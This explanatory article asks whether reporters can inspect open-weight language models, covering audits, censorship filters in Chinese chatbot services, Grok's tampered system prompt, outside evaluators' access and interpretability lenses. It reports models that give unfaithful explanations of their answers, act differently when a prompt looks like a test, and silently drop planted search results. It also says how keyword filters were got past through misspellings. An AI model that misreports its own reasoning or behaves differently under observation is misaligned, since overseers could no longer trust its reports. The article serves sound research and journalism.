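# Can Journalists and Other Non-Specialists Inspect the Internals of AI Models?

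## What is there to inspect inside a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a continuation, one small piece at a time. Companies such as Alibaba and Meta publish some of theirs as open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machine. They can then record every number the model computes between the question and the answer. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability study these numbers, and some of their tools now run in a web browser. It is an open question whether people outside the field, such as reporters or civil society staff, can use these tools to check a claim about a model.

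Suppose a reporter hears that a developer trained its downloadable model to avoid a subject. That would be hidden conditioning, an undisclosed influence on a model's output. The reporter installs the model, asks about the subject and gets two bland paragraphs. The reporter then asks whether the developer trained it to avoid the subject and gets the answer "no."

Bland paragraphs like this are easy to find. In *Why the Chinese Government Taught AI to Lie*, Warden describes running Alibaba's Qwen 3 on a laptop, with no network calls, and asking what happened at Tiananmen Square. Qwen 3 described a large public square in Beijing, mentioned its parades and monuments, and invited a more specific question. Meta's Llama 3.2 answered the same question with a long account of the 1989 protests and the killings that ended them. Both models gave detailed answers about the Los Angeles riots, which suggests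 that Qwen 3 does not simply avoid the subject of civil unrest.

### What the model's own account is worth

The denial in the reporter's case is weak evidence, and a confession would be only slightly stronger. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested whether a model could report a rule that it was known to have learned. Agarwal further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on recipes in which a script had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with substitutes. The training text never mentioned a rule. Afterwards, about 90% of the model's ingredient lists left out all five, compared with 4% before. Yet when prompted to say which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid, the model named an average of only 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before the training.

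In another prompt, Agarwal told each model that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones. The original model, which had no such training, named at least one of the five ingredients in 65% of its answers. The model that had been trained to avoid them named at least one in 19%, so anyone relying on admissions would have picked the wrong model.

The model did better on plainer questions. When Agarwal asked the trained model what it would use for a dish, its answers matched what it later put in or left out of the recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guesses based on each ingredient's average. So the model could predict its own behavior and still fail to list the rule. This result comes from one small model trained on a trivial rule, and real safety training may have different effects.

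A model's explanation of a single answer has a similar problem. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. The sentence made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When a follow-up prompt asked for the reason, three of the four models tested cited the sentence in at most 1.8% of cases. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example where researchers could compare the explanation with the computation. Claude, the company's model, said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. Internally, one path had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Anthropic suspects that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

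A model's explanations of its own answers carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had other models predict how a model would answer a slightly altered question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, but in 5% to 15% of cases they misled every predictor. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. An explanation is therefore worth testing by changing a detail that it implies should not matter and asking the question again.

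### Behavioural audits

A behavioural audit judges a model only by its answers to chosen inputs. Warden's comparison is a very small audit. A larger one might ask a question in hundreds of wordings, or change only the name on a job application and compare the replies. Audits are fast and cheap, and they work on models whose weights are secret. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls them essential for deciding which behaviours deserve a closer look.

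An audit covers a finite set of prompts, so it can much more easily show that a behaviour occurs than that it never occurs. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give the same answers through quite different computations, one of which may fail on inputs that nobody tried. Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

Evasive answers are also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the facts or may have learned to withhold them. Asking the same question repeatedly can sometimes show which. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models questions on politically sensitive subjects many times. They mostly got refusals, deflections and falsehoods, but occasionally a correct answer, so the models held at least some of the facts. How the models represent these facts,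 and what usually keeps them out of the replies, are questions about the models' internals.

### One prompt, from text to next word

*PatchLens*, a browser tool for beginners (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which is short enough to follow all the way through.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 70B splits "Colosseum" into four. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the model from Agarwal's recipe study, each list has 4,096 entries.

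These lists pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A layer has two working parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, though only from earlier ones, so the state at "city" can draw on "Colosseum" but not the other way round. The second part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the numbers already there. The list that the model holds at one layer and one position is an activation. The running state at one position, which each layer reads and adds to, is the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step, the state after layer *n* is a plain sum:

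state after layer *n* = starting list + (attention₁ + perceptron₁) + … + (attentionₙ + perceptronₙ)

This is convenient for anyone who wants to look inside, because each part's contribution is a separate term in the sum.

After the last layer, an output step converts the final state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the Colosseum prompt, "Rome" gets the highest probability. The model makes such a prediction at every position, but only the prediction at the end of the text supplies the next token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs. A finding about a model's internals therefore applies to particular positions in particular runs, and somebody who wants to inspect "the answer" has to decide where in it to look, with many numbers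 to choose from. Llama 3.1 8B produces about 131,000 for each token, counting one activation vector per layer.

### Weights and activations, base models and chat models

Weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed when the model runs. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them. Activations are numbers the model computes anew for each prompt. A download contains the weights but not the activations, so anyone who wants activations has to run the model on some text or have a remote service run it.

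A model's published weights contain no readable rules such as "avoid this subject". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The model also has no log of its training to consult. Lincroft and colleagues explain that each run has only the weights and the prompt, and that it produces a reply about the model's training in the same way as a reply about the Colosseum. The weights might still support some self-knowledge. Barez and colleagues review experiments in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations, and others in which a model was no better at predicting its own settings than those of another model. They conclude that a model's access to its own internals is possible for certain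 tasks but unreliable in general.

Developers usually train a model in stages. They first train it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues documents. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. They then train it on example conversations and graded answers to produce a chat model, which replies as an assistant. Much of a model's refusing and deflecting comes from this later stage. Chat models normally take input in a fixed layout, with markers that show whose turn it is. Casademunt and colleagues left out those markers, had the Qwen3 models continue a plain document instead, and got more true facts on the sensitive subjects. Some of the suppression evidently depends on the chat format. Anyone reporting a finding about a model should therefore state whether it concerns the base or the chat version, and which input format was used.

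### Concepts as directions

Nobody can understand 4,096 numbers just by looking at them. Most of the tools are based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, a line along which the concept varies.

A toy model with only two numbers per activation can be drawn on squared paper, with the first number counted to the right and the second upwards. In this example, "man" is at (3, 1), "woman" at (5, 2), "king" at (1, 5) and "queen" at (3, 6). Getting from "man" to "woman" takes two steps right and one up, and so does getting from "king" to "queen". The arrow (2, 1) is therefore this toy model's direction from male to female, and adding it to "king" gives "queen". To measure how far along this direction a point lies, we multiply its first number by 2 and its second by 1, then add the results. This gives 7 for "man" and "king" and 12 for "woman" and "queen".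 Neither number alone is enough to separate male from female; "man" and "queen", for example, have the same first number. Another direction, (−1, 2), separates royalty from commoners, giving −1 for "man" and "woman" and 9 for "king" and "queen". The two basic operations are changing an activation by adding an arrow and measuring it by multiplying and adding, and they work the same way in 4,096 dimensions.

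Real models are less tidy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists directions reported in particular models for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and a liberal or conservative perspective. It also lists exceptions: days of the week lie on a circle, and one study found a direction for the relation between a country and its capital but not for the relation between a company and its chief executive. Models also seem to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, so a reading of one concept can pick up traces of another.

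The choice of concept matters too. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, researchers who looked for black and white pieces read the board correctly 62% to 75% of the time. When they looked for "my" and "your" pieces instead, they reached 99%. A failed search may only mean that the searcher's categories differ from the model's, which is a real risk for someone looking for "bias" or "censorship".

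### What a model represents and what it uses

Finding a concept in a model's activations shows that the model represents it, but not that the output depends on it. For example, the activations of a model that screens job applications will very probably contain the applicant's sex, since the text includes a first name, but the recommendation might be the same without that information. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers can train a classifier to find a concept in activations that have no causal connection to the output. They would use such findings only to generate hypotheses.

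To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers change the activation that represents it, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the output changes. Anthropic tried this intervention with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Its researchers had observed a representation of Texas partway through the computation, but the model might have memorised the answer without using that representation. When they replaced it with a representation of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

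The same distinction applies to the reporter's case. Suppose the activations contain signs of the 1989 killings while the model writes about parades. The model then represents the subject that its answer leaves out, but this might be true of any model trained on text about Tiananmen Square. If altering one component made the model describe the killings, that would be evidence that the component helps suppress the description. It would still be unclear who put the component there and whether they did so on purpose.

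Interventions can also mislead, because altering a model's activations tends to have some effect whatever the alteration represents. In the experiment with the expert's supposed verdict, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in one model that very accurately tracked which option the sentence had named, and altering the activations along it had a clear effect. Eftekharizadeh then used the same procedure with scrambled labels to build a comparison direction that held no information about the option. Altering the activations along that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

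## Which claims can be checked in the published weights?

A downloaded model is only one part of a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot also writes a system prompt, often connects a search engine, and may use separate software to check inputs and outputs. Each of these can slant or suppress an answer, and none comes with the weights. A reporter who suspects hidden conditioning therefore has to work out where it could be before looking for it inside the model.

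### Where an influence can sit

Gaps and bias can first enter a model through its training data. If a developer leaves out most texts on a subject, the model learns little about it, and if the texts mostly take one side, the model tends to repeat that side. Both effects are in the weights, so they will appear in a downloaded copy. The cause is harder to establish, because many developers publish the weights but not the data, and a gap looks the same whether somebody removed the material or never collected it. The gap may also be unintentional. Gazzetta reports in *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* that the Chinese model DeepSeek gave different amounts of information when asked the same question in Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Gazzetta thinks the most likely explanation is that the developer had collected different texts in the two scripts.

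Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also changes the weights, as in Agarwal's recipe study. A developer can fine-tune a chat model to deflect a political subject, and the downloaded weights would then include that change. If the developer has also published the base model, the version before fine-tuning, a reporter can put the same questions to both models, writing them as a document for the base model. If only the chat model avoids a subject, that suggests the avoidance came from fine-tuning.

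The system prompt is text that the operator's server places before the user's message. The operator can rewrite it in minutes without changing the weights, and a download of the model does not include it. However, some open-weight models come with a template file that contains a short default system prompt, which the software running the model inserts automatically. The file is plain text, so anyone can read it.

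When search is on, the service fetches web pages and adds their text to the prompt. The choice of pages can decide the answer, but the weights contain no information about how the service chooses them. A filter is a separate program that reads the question, the answer or both, and can stop the exchange. The operator usually keeps it on its own server.

Running a model on one's own machine therefore rules out several explanations for its answers. Warden's copy of Qwen 3 made no network calls, so neither a search engine nor a server's filter could have caused its bland description of Tiananmen Square. The cause must be in the weights or in a default prompt on the laptop.

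### Blocking in Chinese chatbot services

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters of five services for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the computer security conference NDSS in 2026. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. A script typed each of the 240 versions into a new chat, one character at a time as a person would. It did this five times on each service, with search switched on.

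The connection between a browser and a chatbot's server is encrypted, but whoever controls the browser can decrypt it. The researchers did so on their own computers and compared what the server sent with what the page displayed. When they asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page displayed only a warning about inappropriate content. The traffic also contained labels that users never see. DeepSeek's server normally gave "stop" as the reason an answer ended, but gave "content_filter" when it blocked one.

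The researchers used these signs to work out when each block happened. Some blocks came at the input stage, before any search or writing began. Others came at the search stage, either before the server sent any search results or after it sent them but before the answer started. For blocks at the output stage, the server sent some or all of an answer, and the page then cut it short or replaced it.

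| Service (company) | Question versions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Stages at which it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 186 | Input (once only), before and after search results, output |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 | Input, after search results, output |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 88 | Input, after search results, output |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | Input, output |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Input, output |

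Except for Baidu-Chat, services that blocked a question at the input stage did so in all five tests. Output blocks were erratic, and only 29 of 349 recurred every time. That is what one would expect from a filter that reacts to the model's answer, which can vary. A reporter who asks a question once could easily miss an output filter.

Excluding input blocks, DeepSeek answered 22% of questions after completing a search, compared with 88% when it skipped the search. The service itself determined when to search, so the questions in the two groups may have differed. Some services also favoured their owners' sites. Baidu-Chat returned a baidu.com link 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's search results came from ByteDance's news platform.

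Ablove and colleagues also recorded short refusals that apparently came from the models themselves rather than from a filter. These appeared in an average of three tests out of five. Users could not always tell the difference, because DeepSeek's input blocks came with no warning and looked like ordinary refusals. Qwen also gave a subtler answer in one of five tests. Asked in Simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, it described a normal rotation of officials. In the other four tests, it mentioned the official account and reports of an extramarital affair. The researchers attribute the odd answer to training, but web search was on, so different web pages could also have contributed.

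They note that the open-weight counterparts of these hosted models lack the filters, so a reporter can run a fairly simple test. If the website blocks a question and a local copy answers it, the cause is probably in the service. If the local copy also evades the question, the cause is more likely to be in the weights. One developer's models can show both patterns. The Qwen website blocked the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at the input stage in both Chinese scripts, and Warden's offline copy of a different Qwen model evaded a similar question.

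Ordinary browsers have a developer panel that shows much of what a page sends and receives, so reading the traffic takes little equipment and no access to a model's internals. The researchers have also published their recorded traffic, with a small program for viewing it.

### The DeepSeek answers that disappeared

In November 2025, eight months after the traffic study, Gazzetta's staff asked DeepSeek hundreds of questions about labour rights in Traditional Chinese. They saw the chatbot begin an answer, then delete it mid-sentence and display "I cannot answer this question". Gazzetta infers that one system drafts the reply and another decides whether to release it, but acknowledges that it could not see inside the model.

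The inference holds for the deletion. A model only adds tokens to the end of a text, so other software must have removed the words already on the screen. The vanishing answers in the test are therefore evidence of a filter in the service. The deleted text also shows that the model could produce at least part of an answer.

Gazzetta reports that the filter allowed mentions of workers' strikes but blocked mentions of independent unions linking several factories. It also allowed a description of how an official complaints channel works but blocked one that called the channel theatre meant to suppress grievances. Gazzetta concludes that the system blocks meanings regardless of wording.

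Its examples do not establish this. The blocked and permitted versions differ in many words at once, and Gazzetta gives no counts. It advises readers to replace "independent unions" with "collective action", but that change would also get past a simple list of forbidden phrases. In the traffic study, every question blocked at the input stage contained a combination of keywords that triggered the filter by itself, and misspellings or similar-sounding characters got all of those questions through. DeepSeek may have changed its filter by November, or its output filter may work differently from its input filter. Changing one phrase at a time, with repeats, would help separate the two explanations. Running the same prompts on DeepSeek's published weights would show which refusals remain without the service.

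### Grok's changed instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. From the replies alone, anyone might have suspected slanted training.

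xAI stated that the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company reversed the change and promised additional checks. It had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February as well, as The Decoder (2025) points out, and it has since posted Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub.

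If this account is right, Grok's weights did not change, and a full inspection of them would not have revealed the new prompt. The behaviour fits the account, since it began suddenly, spread across unrelated questions and lasted a few hours. But xAI is the only source for who changed the prompt and why. The posted prompts are useful for comparison, though readers also have to trust that the server uses the same text.

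The cause is less clear in an episode from July 2025, when Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and xAI removed a directive from its instructions. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, suggested that changes to the prompt had encouraged the bot to reproduce toxic content. He added that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online text. On this view, both the prompt and the weights contributed, because the prompt triggered behavior the model had learned in training. With an open-weight model, a reporter can test this kind of explanation by asking the same questions with and without the suspected instruction.

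### Whether the download matches the product

The comparison between website and download assumes that both use the same model, but users have almost no way to check this. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, a routing service could secretly substitute a different model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the user. Users can't reliably tell from the answers which model produced them.

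As a remedy, Anthropic proposes a cryptographic method in which a provider would commit to a particular model and attach to each response a mathematical proof that this model produced it. If the commitment referred to a published file, a reporter could in principle confirm that a website and a download used the same weights, although a filter could still withhold the response afterwards. Anthropic has released a prototype called FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which is far too much for everyday chat.

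For now, a careful finding has to include the model version and the date. Ablove and colleagues note that all five services in their study had changed since January 2025. A journalist who tests an April download against a November website may be comparing two different models.

The downloaded file can also differ from the developer's original. People often compress a model to fit it onto a laptop by storing each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, the eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 16 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they take up about 4. The rounding alters most of the weights slightly, so the compressed copy may answer some questions differently. Other people fine-tune a model and publish the result under a similar name. Agarwal's recipe model, for example, has the same architecture as Meta's original, but it learned to avoid garlic through fine-tuning that Meta did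 not do.

A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show whether a download is identical to the developer's release, but not what was changed in a compressed or fine-tuned copy. Anyone who finds a behaviour in such a copy should repeat the test on the original before attributing the behaviour to the developer.

### Access to closed models

Reporters cannot download the weights of many leading models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. They can collect a closed model's answers, and some programming interfaces also return the probabilities of a few likely next tokens, which can show that a different answer was nearly as likely. The model's activations stay on the company's servers.

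Selected outside evaluators have more access. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists access to raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before its answer. Companies often withhold these notes from users. Reading them is still different from examining the model's activations, because the notes are text the model has produced.

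In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

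In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals and publish some findings. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience for this work is its own researchers, and says it looks a lot like contract work.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, gives unusually detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read their raw chains of thought and review transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Transluce writes that this access is not comparable to employee-level access.

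That matters because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics objected to the narrow scope and to limits on talking with employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Apollo Research, another of the four, had complained that OpenAI had reduced its assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

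None of these arrangements gives journalists access, and neither company has named a news organisation among its evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies using selected evaluators on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The assessments at OpenAI also concern matters such as deception and resistance to oversight, so they may not address a reporter's question about political slant or discrimination. Reporters can use the published results and the evaluators' accounts of what they were unable to see. Transluce, for instance, has committed to reporting which access requests OpenAI declined.

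### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | What the downloaded weights can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks facts because of its training data | Repeated questions in several wordings and formats, plus the training data itself | Signs that the model holds the facts, but not the reason for a gap |
| The developer trained the model to avoid or slant a subject | Offline tests, a comparison of base and chat versions, and experiments on the internals; training records or testimony for intent | Evidence of the effect, but not of the intent |
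| The operator's instructions cause the behaviour | The system prompt in use at the time and a record of changes to it | A test of whether such an instruction could have this effect |
| The search system favours certain sources | The list of pages retrieved, and the same questions with search off | A comparison without search |
| A filter blocks the answer | Traffic between the browser and the server | A comparison without the filter |
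| The website runs the published model | A cryptographic proof or the operator's records | Sample answers for comparison, which cannot settle the matter |
| A downloaded copy is the developer's original | A checksum that matches the developer's | The file from which to compute the checksum |
| A closed model holds a hidden bias in its internals | A report by evaluators who could examine its activations | Nothing, since the weights are not public |

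## How can a model's intermediate states be read as words?

A model normally applies its output step only after the last layer. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, proposed also applying it to the activations from earlier layers. The method is called the logit lens because "logit" is the technical term for the score a model gives each token.

### The logit lens

In an ordinary run, the model rescales its final state to a standard size and multiplies it by an output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the state, number by number, and adding the results gives that token's score. The logit lens takes the activation after layer *n*, skips all the remaining layers and does the same calculation:

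scores at layer *n* = W · norm(hₙ)

Here hₙ is the activation, norm is the model's final rescaling and W is the output matrix. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading. Barez and colleagues omit the rescaling from their formula, but *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) and most software include it because the output matrix normally receives rescaled states.

A toy model with two numbers per activation and a three-word vocabulary shows the arithmetic. Its output matrix has the rows (5, 0) for "Rome", (0, 5) for "Paris" and (−5, 5) for "the". The model rescales each activation by dividing it by its length. Midway through the model, the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). "Rome" then scores 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, "Paris" scores 4 and "the" scores 1.

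| Layer | Activation | Rescaled | Rome | Paris | the | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (−4, 3) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −4 | 3 | 7 | the |
| Middle | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 4 | 1 | Paris |
| Last | (8, 6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 4 | 3 | −1 | Rome |

Only the last row is the model's actual prediction. Each of the other rows approximates what the model would predict if the computation stopped at that layer. The middle row's scores convert to a high probability for "Paris" (71%), even though the model never gives that answer.

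In real models, the early rows often look like noise. Training fits the output matrix to the final state, and early layers may arrange their numbers differently. Early states also hold little information beyond the current token and those near it. Barez and colleagues report that early readings tend to spread over many tokens and later ones narrow towards the answer, though in some pattern-completion tasks the readings stay flat until the last few layers. Late states are easier to read because the remaining layers add only a few more terms to the running sum.

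### What a fitted lens changes

A fitted lens adds a translation step before the output matrix. Suppose the toy model's middle layer stores its two numbers in the opposite order from the last layer. A matrix that swaps them turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), and the reading changes from "Paris" to "Rome". In that case, "Paris" appeared only because the numbers were read in the wrong order, and it was not a provisional answer.

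Belrose and colleagues introduced an early version of this idea, the tuned lens, in 2023. They had found the plain logit lens unreliable on some models, according to *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026). They trained a matrix and a constant offset for each layer so that the reading would match the model's final output. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the problem they hoped to correct as a rotation, meaning that the middle layers hold the information but along different axes.

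But a lens trained to match the model's final answer tends to show that answer even in layers where the model is still computing something else. Anthropic's researchers compared lenses on a question that required Claude to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" starting 38% of the way through the layers. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant offset, which is the same for every prompt.

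### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic announced an alternative in July 2026, in *A global workspace in language models*. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), explains how to fit it. The method measures how much small changes in an intermediate state change the model's final state.

Raising the first number of an activation slightly and letting the run continue shifts the numbers in the final state a little, both at the same position and at later positions that draw on it. Repeating this for every number in the activation produces a table of sensitivities, called a Jacobian. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. In practice, software calculates it by working backwards from the final state.

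A table from a single prompt partly reflects how that prompt happens to use a concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the tables over all positions in 1,000 text samples, each 128 tokens long. This gives one fixed matrix per layer:

Jₙ = average of ∂h(final, position t′) / ∂h(layer *n*, position t), over prompts and all t′ ≥ t

scores at layer *n* = W · norm(Jₙ · hₙ)

The fraction in the first line is the table of sensitivities. If Jₙ is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, the second line becomes the logit lens formula. The logit lens is the special case that assumes all layers use the same arrangement of numbers. This assumption is nearly true in the last few layers, where the two lenses agree.

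The average includes later positions, so the top words are those that an activation tends to make the model say at some point, not necessarily next. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

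The lens's readings also followed the order of a calculation. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers of Opus 4.5. In another test, an automated tester gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the model left them out of its reply without explanation. At one position in those results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had detected an attempt to manipulate it.

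On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found those steps more reliably than either of the other lenses, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on some sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the steps that precede an answer.

The lens also has several reported weaknesses. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers make no sense either. The lens has one direction per token, so "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". It also lists words without the relations between them, so a reading with "government", "protest" and "kill" would not show who killed whom, or whether the model represented the killing as real.

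### What outside researchers found

The results above come from Claude, whose weights are not public, so tests on open-weight models are more useful to a reporter. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 text samples. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports reproducing several of the findings. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such lenses, shows "spiders" at the top of a Qwen model's reading for a similar question about legs. The site warns, however, that swaps easily overshoot on smaller models.

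Nanda considered a simpler explanation for the swaps that requires no intermediate step. The directions for "France" and "Paris" might overlap, so that replacing "France" with "China" would also replace some "Paris" with "Beijing". Anthropic's team had tested for this by swapping the intermediate concept and the final answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which is hard to explain by overlap alone. Nanda found this convincing for Claude, but in some of the Qwen prompts the two kinds of swap worked about equally well. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others falsely, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

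In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that an average of many sensitivity tables need not behave like any one of them, and show that it differs visibly from the individual tables in four open-weight models. They also work out that the averaged lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, stay steady from one token to the next and are similar in different contexts. A document's overall topic fits that description better than a word's grammatical role does. By the same reasoning, a concept that affects the output in opposite ways in different contexts could partly cancel out, which matters when looking for a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions.

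Anthropic also invited comments from neuroscientists, because its paper compares the representations that the lens finds to a "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop that theory, welcome the comparison but question the estimate that about 25 concepts are active at once, since several of the words may describe one object or scene. A list of top words may therefore represent fewer separate thoughts than it has words.

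One attempt to use the Jacobian lens on much smaller models, GPT-2 small (124 million weights) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), failed. The tester, who was neither an AI researcher nor a developer, had AI write the code and ran it on an Intel Mac. The tester first compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting it on more text did not help.

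The Jacobian lens's failure at next-token prediction on GPT-2 agrees with Anthropic's own results, in which it also came last on this measure in Claude. Its worse performance at predicting tokens one to five places further on is harder to dismiss, because its fitting takes later positions into account. Neither measure tests whether the lens can find an unspoken step such as "spider", so the main claim remains untested on GPT-2.

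A separate engineering test on GPT-2 medium found the same weakness at next-token prediction and traced it to a few very strong directions associated with grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Jₙ, which moves the result towards the logit lens, improved the predictions. At layer 12, the mixture scored 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens alone. It is still unclear how large a model must be for the Jacobian lens to be worth using, and models that fit on a laptop may be near the minimum size.

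The amateur tester also found a false success. A modified lens appeared to do better at 7 of 11 layers, but it had scored well by listing common tokens. Across all 60 test prompts, its top word was always one of the same nine generic filler words. Running a lens on several unrelated prompts is a quick way to catch this, because words that appear for every prompt give no information about a particular one.

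### When a reading misleads

Even a lens that works correctly can show a word that has no effect on the answer, because later layers can overwrite it, as they did with "Paris" in the toy model. Lincroft and colleagues describe a workshop participant who was looking for gender stereotypes and entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The word "steward" ranked high in several layers, but the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The intermediate reading is real, but it does not show that the model would call a woman a steward. The prompt also asked for a gendered counterpart, so a word like "steward" was to be expected.

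*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens on letter-counting questions to find the layers where a wrong answer overwrote a correct one. A similar trace could show where a model drops a politically sensitive fact, but not why.

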